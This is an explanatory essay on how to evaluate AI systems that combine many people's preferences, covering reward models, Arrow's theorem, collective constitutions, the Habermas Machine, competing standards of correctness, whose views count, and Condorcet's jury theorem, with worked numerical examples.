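# Criteria for Evaluating AI Systems That Aggregate Human Preferences

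## What preference-aggregating AI systems do and how they are judged

A preference-aggregating AI system combines many people's preferences into one collective choice. That choice may be a score for each reply a chatbot could give, a list of principles for the chatbot to follow, or a written statement that a divided group can accept. Companies that build large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, need a way to do this because a single model must serve a huge number of people who disagree about how it should behave.

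The mathematics of preference aggregation comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups can reach decisions from their members' views. The field goes back to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*). In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) urged AI developers to borrow from the theory, partly to avoid mistakes that voting theorists had already found.

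### Four shared steps

These systems all collect preferences, combine them, extend the result to new cases and act on it. An election needs little more than the first two steps, since voters choose among candidates on the ballot. A chatbot also depends heavily on the third, because it receives prompts that no participant saw and can answer each in countless ways. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a system must generalize at this step: from compared responses to uncompared ones, from selected prompts to whatever users type, and from the sampled raters to the wider population.

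The most familiar example is a reward model, a learned function that gives each possible response a single score. Raters compare pairs of responses. Developers fit the scores to the raters' choices, then train a language model to write responses that score highly.

Another kind of system produces a constitution, a written list of principles for a model to follow. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 passed moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. A statement accepted by 90% of one group and 30% of the other scores 0.27, while a statement accepted by 70% of each group scores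 0.49. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements, reworded them as instructions for choosing between two responses, and trained a model on them.

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, drafts statements of common ground for small groups. Each member writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a batch of candidate statements (for example, 32), and another predicts how each member would rank them. The Schulze method, a standard voting procedure, combines the predicted rankings to select a winner. The group then criticises the winning statement, and the system runs another round with the criticisms as added input. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests with 5,734 participants, who preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators.

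The Habermas Machine takes these steps in a different order. It first predicts how each person would rank statements they have never read, then combines the predicted rankings. An unfair result could therefore come from bad predictions or from a bad way of combining them, and someone who sees only the final statement can't tell which. For this reason, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) treats fair ranking and fair aggregation as separate design problems.

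### Learning a score from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model to produce outputs that score highly on a reward model learned from human comparisons. To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula that links the chance of one response winning a comparison to the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

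Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job without another lined up. Response A recommends staying, and response B sets out considerations on each side. If 75 of 100 raters pick A, the formula has to return 0.75, which it does when A's score exceeds B's by about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3). The formula depends only on this gap, so scores of 6.1 and 5 give the same result as scores of 1.1 and 0.

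The figure of 75 can arise in very different ways. All 100 raters might find the responses nearly equal, each picking A three times out of four, or 75 might firmly want a recommendation while 25 firmly object to a chatbot telling anyone what to do with their career. The fitted gap is 1.1 in either case. Halpern and colleagues point out that the usual method treats conflicting choices as noisy readings of one shared standard. This does little harm when people share a standard, but when they don't, fitting the scores settles their disagreement by a definite rule, whether or not anyone chose it. Under idealised conditions, that rule ranks responses by their Borda score, which is how often a response is preferred to another drawn at random.

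The last step, reinforcement learning, can magnify the effects of the fitting. It shifts the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and developers set how strong this shift is. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised solution, training multiplies a response's original probability by exp(β × score), where β is the strength of the shift. If the original model wrote A and B equally often, a β of 1 makes A three times as likely as B, which happens to match the split among the raters. A β of 5 makes A 243 times as likely, so users almost never see B, the response the 25 objectors preferred. An evaluator who inspects only the reward model would miss this.

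### Profiles, rules and axioms

A preference profile lists everyone's preferences over the options. An aggregation rule turns a preference profile into one collective choice or ranking. Social choice theorists define a rule by its inputs and outputs, so two programs with different code implement the same rule if they return the same result for every profile. This definition suits AI systems well because a system can have an aggregation rule that nobody at the company wrote down, and an evaluator can look for that rule by comparing the system's inputs with its outputs.

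Many rules are possible, even for a small group. With three voters, two options and no abstentions, there are eight possible profiles, or combinations of votes, and a rule can assign either option or a tie to each. That makes 3^8, or 6,561, possible rules, most of them absurd. For example, under one, the second voter decides every outcome, and under another, the option that the majority rejected always wins.

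Theorists use axioms to narrow down the possible aggregation rules. An axiom is a precisely stated property that a rule should always have, such as never overriding a unanimous preference. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May showed that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that satisfies four axioms. It accepts every possible profile, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds in the right direction when a voter changes sides, with a single switch enough to break a tie.

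The word "always" in that definition distinguishes an axiom from an experimental result. The Habermas Machine's developers analysed their deliberation groups and found that successful statements took in dissenting views while respecting the majority position. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects that minorities had this influence only on average across the experiments, and that a minority needs a guarantee for every group that might ever deliberate. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because an average does little for the particular minority that the system passed over.

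A system can also satisfy an axiom without giving people any influence over its outputs. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating a whole AI system as an aggregation rule, with the people it affects as the voters and its possible outputs as the candidates. The paper notes that a system that ignores everybody satisfies anonymity, the axiom of treating all voters alike. It therefore looks for properties that secure some influence, beginning with participation, which requires that nobody get a worse result because they stated a preference and which some well-known voting rules fail.

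### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

May's result holds only when there are two options. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the safe dose of a medicine, and the chatbot can answer in full, answer with a warning, or refuse. Three people rank these responses.

- Ana wants the full answer most, then the warning, then the refusal.
- Ben wants the warning most, then the refusal, then the full answer.
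- Chloe wants the refusal most, then the full answer, then the warning (she thinks warnings only give people false confidence).

In majority votes on each pair, the full answer beats the warning with the votes of Ana and Chloe, the warning beats the refusal with the votes of Ana and Ben, and the refusal beats the full answer with the votes of Ben and Chloe. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Whichever response the chatbot gives, there is another that two of the three people prefer.

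A reward model can't represent this circle, because it gives each response a numerical score, and if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must score higher than C. Fitted to these three people's preferences, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although the people actually split two to one. A developer reading the scores would conclude that people don't much mind which response they get.

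It is less clear how often cycles occur in practice. Cycles would be probable in large electorates if every possible profile were equally likely, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

Majority voting might just be a poor choice of rule for three options. Arrow asked whether any rule could do better. He considered rules that take in everyone's ranking of the options and return one ranking for the group, and he set five conditions:

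- The rule accepts any combination of individual rankings, however much people disagree.
- It returns a complete ranking with no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two, and what people think of some third option makes no difference. Theorists call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives.
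- No single person's strict preferences settle the group's ranking whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are two or more people and three or more options. Majority voting on each pair of options meets every condition except the ban on cycles.

One way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to stop requiring the rule to handle every profile. If Chloe ranked the warning second instead of last, all three people's preferences would fit a line from full answer to refusal, with each person liking options less the further they are from their favourite. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, proved that majority voting doesn't cycle on such profiles, and here the warning would beat both rivals. But the public's views on a chatbot may not fit such a line. Another way is to collect more than rankings, such as how strongly each person feels. That avoids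 the theorem, provided that one person's strength of feeling can meaningfully be compared with another's, which Arrow denied.

The usual solution is to give up independence of irrelevant alternatives, as almost all familiar voting methods for three or more options do. Many rules then become available, but they can produce different results from the same votes. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with an example of 23 voters and three options.

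| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices. A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Ranked pairs uses the head-to-head majorities. These form a cycle here, so the method drops the narrowest, A's one-vote win over B, and B wins. Each option therefore wins under a respectable rule on the same ballots. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, calls the choice of method itself a value judgement, and it is hard to see what else could decide among these three rules.

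Arrow's theorem limits what evaluators can ask of an AI system that works from rankings. No rule passes every reasonable test, so a single failure doesn't by itself show that a system is bad. It is more useful to compare which condition each rule violates, how often it does so on the preference profiles that occur in practice, and who is worse off as a result. As a starting point, Bachmann and colleagues suggest running a system on many test inputs and counting how often it violates an axiom. This gives evaluators a rate they can compare across systems instead of a pass or fail verdict. They add that the rate would depend heavily on the test inputs, and that suitable benchmarks still have to be developed.

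### Three kinds of criterion

Arrow's conditions concern only how preferences are combined. But people may want something because they are mistaken about the facts, and somebody had to choose the rule. An evaluator therefore needs criteria for the preferences themselves, the rule that combines them, and the way that rule was chosen.

Factual correctness means that the system's claims, and the beliefs on which the preferences rest, are true. In a familiar example from social choice theory, two men both prefer fighting a duel to calling it off because each overestimates his chances of winning. A rule that respects unanimous preferences would select the duel, even though no single estimate of the odds could make it attractive to both men. Testing the rule against axioms about respecting preferences would not reveal the error, because the error is in the men's beliefs.

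Aggregation fidelity is how closely a system's output follows from the preferences it was given, under a stated rule. Without that rule, an evaluator can't check fidelity, because a system that returned A, B or C for the 23 voters above could be perfectly faithful, depending on the rule it was supposed to follow.

The third kind of criterion concerns the meta-level procedure, which is a procedure for choosing the aggregation rule, the participants or the criteria themselves. Evaluators ask who made those choices and what entitled them to. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the public voted on statements, but the researchers decided to recruit only Americans, to screen out people unfamiliar with generative AI, and to multiply the agreement rates of the two groups. They also kept 95 distinct ideas because the constitution written by the AI company Anthropic had 95. The researchers give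 their reasons and call several of these decisions subjective, but participants did not vote on them.

Many constitutions involve no public vote. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) states that the document directly shapes the model's behaviour. More than a dozen outside reviewers saw it before publication. One of them, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, later observed that Anthropic had been open that this was not a constitution "flowing from the governed", as Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports. His observation would hold however good the document's contents were. Bachmann and colleagues think that questions such as how much weight to give each group's preferences should themselves be settled democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advisers.

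A system can do well on one kind of criterion and badly on another. Suppose a health service builds an advice chatbot and asks 1,000 patients whether it should recommend antibiotics for a cold. The patients agree beforehand to go by simple majority. Antibiotics do nothing against cold viruses, but 700 patients believe they do and vote yes, so the chatbot recommends antibiotics. It has followed the patients' preferences exactly, under a rule they chose, but it gives bad medical advice. Asking more patients might not help. If voters decide independently and each is more likely to be wrong than right, the chance of a correct majority shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

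Now suppose an engineer sees the problem and, without telling anyone, counts each doctor's or nurse's answer 20 times. The count is now 1,250 noes to 700 yeses, and the chatbot correctly advises patients to do without antibiotics. The advice follows from the weighted count, but nobody authorised the weights, and the patients still believe their votes counted equally. If the patients had agreed at the outset to give clinicians that extra weight, the same code would have produced the same advice with their authority, so testing the chatbot's answers cannot show whether the weights were authorised.

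## Deciding whose preferences count and what standard to apply

The antibiotics chatbot followed its patients' majority vote and gave bad medical advice. Whether it succeeded depends on what counts as a correct output, which an evaluator has to decide before testing. Philosophers and AI researchers have defended several standards, some of which the chatbot meets and others it fails: satisfying the preferences people express, maximising their total welfare, giving them what they would want if they were better informed, conforming to moral truth, and following a fair procedure whatever its result.

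### Expressed preferences and total welfare

The simplest standard is to satisfy elicited preferences, the preferences people express when asked. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that Ouyang and colleagues, who applied RLHF to the language model GPT-3 in 2022, described their method this way. To test whether a system meets this standard, an evaluator can show its outputs and some alternatives to a new sample of people from the same group and count how often they choose the system's, a test the antibiotics chatbot would pass.

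In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) considers a similar standard, in which the system infers preferences from behaviour. Behavioural data are easy to get, and economists have long used them. But people want things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction, and they have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. People who have had few opportunities may also learn to want little, so a system that gives them what they want will leave them where they are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also criticize the standard but accept it for narrow tasks. Someone buying groceries or planning a trip usually knows how to weigh cost against quality, and a score learned from such choices does little damage.

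Utilitarians would judge the chatbot by its effect on total welfare. AI researchers who take this view often rely on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person has consistent preferences over risky prospects, so that a number can represent how much they want each outcome. It assumes that the AI system is consistent in the same way, and that everyone shares the same beliefs about how likely the outcomes are. Lastly, whenever everyone prefers one prospect to another, the system must prefer it too. It follows that the system's valuation of any outcome x is a weighted sum of the individual valuations:

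U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't determine the size of the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person they would be should treat every possibility as equally likely. The patients in the antibiotics case don't meet the condition on shared beliefs, because they disagree about whether the drugs work.

Evidence about welfare has to come from how people's lives go. For the chatbot, an evaluator would measure recovery times and side effects, regardless of what patients thought of the advice. For a general-purpose assistant, an evaluator might look at the goods Gabriel finds in most accounts of well-being, such as health, security, education, autonomy and social relationships.

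Critics object that nobody can put one person's gain and another's loss on a common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply in part that if one person avoids the inconvenience of a mask and another falls severely ill as a result, the illness plainly matters more. They add that every such comparison needs a moral justification, which the mathematics of utility can't supply. Gabriel also objects that punishing an innocent scapegoat might prevent violence and serve a society's interests, yet still be wrong. A defender of welfare can add rights as a constraint, but then total welfare is no longer the only standard.

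### Why an aggregation rule is not a standard

Adding up people's answers may not give even a rough measure of their welfare, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain. Welfare preferences concern how a person's own life goes. All-things-considered preferences take in everything the person thinks important, including law, morality and other people. Elicited preferences are whatever a particular method collects, and they may match neither of the other two.

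Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are decent evidence about enjoyment but poor evidence about whether the chatbot should produce the stories, because the developers didn't ask users to consider the authors.

Paid raters' answers are even further from welfare. Developers usually ask raters how helpful, harmless or truthful a response is, so they judge it against a criterion rather than report what they would like to receive. If most raters fail to recognise an antisemitic trope, the majority will rate it harmless, and counting their judgements accurately will not help the people the trope hurts.

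Even honest answers about one's own welfare can mislead, because a choice between two options shows which one a person prefers but not by how much. Suppose nine people on a bus would rather travel without masks, and a tenth, who has a weak immune system, wants everyone to wear one. The vote is nine to one against masks, but if going without them gives each of the nine 1 unit of welfare and takes 50 from the tenth, total welfare is 41 units lower than if everyone wore one. Social choice theorists can calculate how large such losses can get under a given voting rule.

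Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers should distinguish an aggregation rule from a standard of rightness. A standard of rightness defines what makes an outcome correct, while an aggregation rule is part of a procedure for reaching correct outcomes with limited time and information. On this view, elicited preferences are information about what matters, and developers should pick the rule that makes the best use of that information.

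Someone can therefore accept total welfare as the standard and still reject equal votes. For judgements of harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from the people most exposed to it or even, where disagreement is severe, giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. These people might deserve priority, or they might know more about the effects. For example, copyright holders might get a veto over the short stories. The engineer who counted each clinician's answer 20 times used a rule of this kind, and it worked better for patients' health than equal votes. Equal votes may still be the right choice, but anyone who defends them has to say whether they lead to good results or are valuable because they are fair.

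### What people would want if they knew more

Most of the 700 patients who voted for antibiotics would presumably change their minds if they knew the facts. This suggests judging a system by the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed, an approach Harsanyi supported. An evaluator can test part of this approach by giving a random half of the patients a plain summary of what antibiotics do, letting everyone vote, and comparing the chatbot's advice with how the informed half voted.

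The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took the idea much further in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a superintelligent system that does what existing humans would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it could, considered all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly and had more self-control. The system would act on these extrapolated wants only to the extent that most people shared them. For example, nearly everyone might want the system not to turn them into paperclips but still disagree on other matters. Arbital recommends the proposal only to developers who are extremely confident that they can make an AI pursue a complicated goal.

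Part of Yudkowsky's motive was fairness. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that an AI's programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. Yudkowsky also had doubts about his paper. He wrote in its opening that he planned to have an unexpected insight in late June, then added in an update that it had taken two days, though he thought the text was still fairly accurate. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately, and thought he had conflated the process an AI should start from with a description of a nice place to live.

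Extrapolated preferences are a difficult standard for evaluators to apply because nobody can observe them. An evaluator can record how the patients vote after reading a summary, but not what they would want after considering every argument at superhuman speed. A developer could therefore defend almost any output by claiming that people would approve of it after enough reflection.

Baum also doubts that more reflection reliably improves people's views. The philosopher David Benatar argues from carefully considered premises that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum presumes that Benatar didn't wish for extinction before he considered the question, and counts this as a case where idealisation made someone's views worse. A defender of idealisation could reply that if the argument is sound, its conclusion is merely unwelcome. Baum's example doesn't refute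 that reply, but both sides need some standard other than what reflection produces to call the later view better or worse.

There is also more than one way to idealise preferences, since people might reflect alone or in groups, and for a short time or a long one. Yudkowsky preferred to imagine people growing up further together, hoping that company would make them nicer, while Baum points to groupthink and to how much good moral philosophy people have written alone. Some preferences also change for reasons other than learning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention people whose values drift, or who choose a new way of life. Neither their earlier nor their later preferences are better informed, so telling a system to follow informed preferences doesn't settle which ones it should serve.

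Gabriel adds that a fully informed person who reasons consistently can still have cruel or self-destructive aims. Kantian philosophers reply that rationality also governs the choice of aims, so someone who devoted their life to counting blades of grass would be irrational even if they counted well. This standard would rule out the worst preferences, but its proponents disagree about which aims are rational.

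### Idealised advisers can still disagree

If ideal conditions made everyone agree, there would be no conflicting preferences left to combine. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, examines this possibility in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about. Ideal-adviser theories hold that moral facts depend on what suitably idealised people would prefer. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. An ideal observer is an otherwise normal person who knows every non-moral fact, can imagine anything, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent.

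Michael Smith, another philosopher in this tradition, argues that such advisers must agree. On his account, fully rational people can justify their desires in a way that others could also recognise as a justification. Adler spells out how the argument might go. Suppose two advisers have the same complete information and know each other's preferences. If those preferences differ, the first can't regard her own as justifiable to the second, who has reasoned just as well from the same facts. So at least one of them isn't fully rational.

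The argument fails if a justification may refer to the person giving it. One adviser could prefer Renaissance painting because it fits the aesthetic values she has held since childhood, and another could prefer modern painting for the same kind of reason. Each can see why the other's preference makes sense without sharing it. In Adler's moral example, Sarah sets aside her own position in society and favours much higher income taxes, even if they substantially reduce overall well-being, because equality fits her deepest values. She is impartial and may be fully informed, yet an equally informed adviser with different values could reject her view. Adler thinks one can reasonably accept or reject Smith's conception of rationality, so an evaluator can't simply assume agreement.

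Adler then asks how to combine the advisers' rankings if they do differ. He keeps three of Arrow's conditions: the advisers may have any combination of rankings, unanimous preferences prevail, and the collective ranking of two options depends only on how the advisers rank those two. He adds that all advisers count equally, and that if every adviser ranks one option at least as high as another, so does the collective ranking. Unlike Arrow, he allows the collective ranking to have gaps, where neither of two options is better and they aren't equally good.

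With three or more options, exactly one rule meets these conditions. Under this rule, which Adler calls the Unanimity Rule, one option is at least as good as another only if every adviser ranks it at least as high. A single dissenter among a million is therefore enough to leave two options unranked against each other.

This gives an AI system very little to go on. Adler expects advisers to agree that torturing no babies is better than torturing ten, but he finds it easier to believe that they would disagree about whether physical injury, loss of liberty or pain is the worst harm. A chatbot asked about such a trade-off must still answer, so its developers need a rule for the disagreements that remain. Coherent extrapolated volition needs one too. Acting where "most" people agree already involves an aggregation rule. In a passage Baum quotes, Yudkowsky also suggested a different rule, under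 which a strong preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one held by 60%.

### Moral truth and fair procedures

Some philosophers, including Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, hold that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. If they are right, even a unanimous and fully informed public could be mistaken, and a system would be correct when its outputs matched the facts. No instrument detects moral facts, so in practice an evaluator can instead check a system against a particular moral theory, or against judgements that almost everyone holds with great confidence, such as that torturing babies is wrong.

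Gabriel objects to building a supposedly true moral theory into AI for two reasons. First, every leading Western theory has strongly counterintuitive implications in some known cases or leaves too much undecided. Second, even if philosophers found the right theory, they probably couldn't persuade everyone else with evidence and argument, so developers who built it in would be imposing their values on people who reasonably disagree. A defender of moral truth can reply that, as Gabriel himself stresses, past societies accepted serious injustices and ours may be doing the same. It is hard to say that a whole society was wrong without appealing to something beyond its opinions. This reply supports leaving room to correct a system's values later, but it provides no method for deciding which present values are mistaken.

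Gabriel would rather look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can all accept. He considers three ways to find them:

- **Overlapping consensus.** People endorse the same principles for their own different reasons, as many do with human rights.
- **A veil of ignorance.** People choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or social position. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and might insist that it benefit the worst-off most.
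- **Social choice.** People's views go into a combined judgement, or people settle on principles through voting and public discussion.

To test a system against this standard, an evaluator studies how its makers arrived at its principles. This includes checking who took part, whether anyone had an arbitrary advantage, and whether people still endorse the principles after seeing them at work. People can endorse the same principles but disagree about what they mean. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents in which Jobin and colleagues found that the documents converged on transparency, justice, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy, but differed substantially over what these words meant. They also found little participation from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia.

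Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend a related view, contractualism, which holds that AI systems should follow norms that the affected people negotiate and that none of them can reasonably reject. People may not agree on such norms, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow norms people *would* agree to, that groups can run separate systems where these do little harm to outsiders, and that even rivals have reason to accept minimal safety standards. They also expect agreement on norms to be easier than agreement on a single scale for ranking all outcomes. The replies about separate systems and minimal standards seem stronger to the extent that they rely on what people actually do. Hypothetical agreement has the same weakness as extrapolated preferences, because somebody has to work out what people would accept and nobody can check the answer directly.

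A fair procedure can also produce a bad result, as the patients' vote did. One response is to count a vote as fair only if the voters were informed. Another is to accept the result as correct because the patients had a right to decide. People who give the second response treat the procedure as the standard, so the warning against confusing the two doesn't apply to them.

Baum points out that it is circular to defend voting on the ground that crowds reach better answers and then measure "better" by the crowd's own opinion. The claim that crowds are wise makes sense only given an independent standard, and an evaluator can use that standard to check how well voting performs.

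### Standing, measurement and aggregation

All of these standards leave open whose lives or opinions count. Baum divides the design of any system that follows society's views into three decisions: standing (whose views to include), measurement (how to find out those views), and aggregation (how to combine them). Designers have to make these decisions themselves, because the process can't begin until they are made. Baum compares this with women's suffrage in the United States, where the people who first voted to let women vote were men.

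A company that trains a reward model on paid raters' comparisons has chosen to count the raters' preferences, perhaps without thinking of this as a decision. Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes a system's direct users from other people its decisions affect, its designers, and society at large. In the chapter's example, an AI assistant helps academics review conference papers. The reviewers are the direct users, so their preferences are the obvious ones to collect. But people who submitted papers also have a great deal at stake, and a reviewer who likes writing harsh reviews may prefer an assistant that makes them harsher.

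The way preferences are measured can further narrow the group whose preferences count. Suppose a senior professor with little teaching writes 800-word reviews, while an equally expert junior researcher who works 60 hours a week writes 400-word reviews. Developers who treat length as a sign of quality will collect more data from the professor. The assistant will then suit the professor better, and the professor will use it more. The junior researcher will gradually drop out of the data, even though both people's preferences were formally supposed to count.

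Some groups can't take part at all. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and elections routinely exclude children. Animals can't fill in questionnaires and future people don't exist yet, so someone has to speak for them, which raises the question of who. Baum also considers AI systems that might one day merit standing. Anyone could copy such a system many times, and if each copy had a vote, the copies could outvote everyone else.

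### One system, several verdicts

Baum's main example is the self-driving car. Driving faster suits the passengers but uses more energy and does more harm to almost everyone else. In a study by Mersky and Samaras that Baum cites, energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how engineers programmed the car, which adds up to a large amount of energy across a global fleet.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 300 ride in self-driving cars. The software has learned from the riders' behaviour to drive fast by default, and an evaluator must say whether this is correct. In the car, 240 riders choose the fast setting and 60 choose the slow one. But people don't always approve of their own habits, and when the evaluator asks how the cars ought to drive, only 120 riders say fast and 180 say slow. The other 700 adults make no choices in the car, so the evaluator has to ask them, and 630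 want the cars to drive slowly.

The evaluator could also add up gains and losses instead of votes. Suppose fast driving gives each rider 10 units of welfare and takes 2 from every other resident. Emissions from the cars will also take 0.3 units from each of 10,000 people living 50 years from now. Many economists discount future losses, which means counting them for less the further off they are. A rate of 3% a year shrinks the future people's total loss from 3,000 units to about 684.

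| Standing | Measurement | Aggregation | Is the fast default correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riders | Choices in the car | Majority | Yes, 240 to 60 |
| Riders | Opinions on how cars should drive | Majority | No, 180 to 120 |
| All residents | Riders' choices, others' opinions | Majority | No, 690 to 310 |
| All residents | Gains and losses | Sum | Yes, a net gain of 1,600 |
| Residents and future people | Gains and losses, no discounting | Sum | No, a net loss of 1,400 |
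| Residents and future people | Gains and losses, 3% discounting | Sum | Yes, a net gain of 916 |

The cars behave identically in every row. An evaluator who reported only that the default was correct would hide most of the reasoning, and a company could pick whichever row made its product look best.

The choice of discount rate determines the verdict in this example, which reverses at about 1.3% a year. Measuring people's attitudes to time won't settle which rate to use. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which the measured rates ran from −6%, which makes future losses count for more than present ones, to infinity, which makes them count for nothing. Much of the spread seems to come from differences in how the researchers measured the rates.

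Baum concludes that the choice of who counts can matter more than the choice between following society's views and following a fixed moral theory. A car programmed to maximise welfare, including that of future people, might well slow down, and a car that obeyed a vote in which future people had representatives might do the same. If both designs excluded future people, both cars might speed up again.

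## Checking factual correctness

The verdicts on the self-driving cars depended on factual assumptions as well as values. If the cars' emissions did three times as much harm as the evaluator assumed, the result in the last row of the table would change from a net gain of 916 units to a net loss of 452. Residents can vote on how much future people should count, but their votes don't change how much emissions harm those people. An evaluator therefore has to identify the factual assumptions behind a collective decision and check them against evidence.

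### Separating facts from values

Suppose the health service from the antibiotics example asks patients whether its chatbot should recommend a body scan to everyone over 50. A yes or no answer mixes two judgements. The factual judgement is whether the scan prevents at least one death for every 1,000 people scanned. The value judgement is whether preventing one death per 1,000 would be worth the false alarms, which send healthy people for painful biopsies. A patient who doubts that the scan works can still make the value judgement by supposing that it does.

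The evaluator can check the factual answers against clinical trials, but no trial could show that a patient is wrong to dread a biopsy more than a small risk of death. For the evaluative answers, the evaluator checks whether the system combined them as it was supposed to and, in a separate test, whether it summarised them faithfully.

The factual and evaluative parts may also call for different weights, which a single vote on the recommendation can't apply. On a factual question, it makes sense to give more weight to people who are more often right. For evaluative questions, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that total utility is highest when each vote counts in proportion to what the voter stands to gain or lose. So a radiologist might deserve extra weight on whether scans save lives, and a patient who faces a biopsy might deserve it on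 whether the false alarms are acceptable.

In practice the two parts are hard to separate. Someone who calls a scan "safe" is both estimating its risk and accepting it. People's values also affect their estimates. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite research in which people judged ideologically convenient claims more probable, so patients who hate biopsies may underrate the scan's benefits even when asked about those benefits separately.

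One remedy is to ask people what they would want if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. For example, the 700 patients who voted for antibiotics could say what the chatbot should recommend if antibiotics did nothing for a cold. Kazeev and Phan consider this a real but partial improvement, because people's existing beliefs can still distort their answers, and because it still treats accuracy as a preference when it ought to depend on the facts.

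Even unanimous preferences can rest on beliefs that can't all be true. For example, two duellists may both want to fight because each overestimates his chances of winning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such agreement spurious unanimity. To detect it, an evaluator can ask people what they expect to happen as well as what they want, then check whether any single set of expectations would support everyone's preference.

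### When a majority finds the truth

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the conditions under which Condorcet's jury theorem shows that voting is a good way to answer a factual question. There are exactly two possible answers, everyone picks one, and the majority decides. All voters have the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half. They vote independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

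For an odd number of voters n, each right with probability p, the chance of a correct majority adds up the chances of every result in which more than half are right:

P(correct majority) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every k greater than n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right.

| Number of voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
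| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, about 61 will be right on average. A majority needs only 51, so the group is unlikely to choose the wrong answer. If each has a 45% chance, about 45 will be right on average, and the group is unlikely to choose the right answer. Both of these unlikely results become rarer as more people vote, so a larger vote helps when errors are scattered but makes a wrong result more likely when most people share a misconception.

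These percentages apply before the votes are counted. After that, the probability that the majority is right depends on the margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) calculates that with 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. The formula is 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ), where p is each adviser's probability of being right and d is the margin. Only the margin matters, not the total number of votes, so a majority of 8 to 6 is exactly as likely to be right as a majority of 2 to 0. A developer who attached 93.8% to every answer would overstate the reliability of the close ones.

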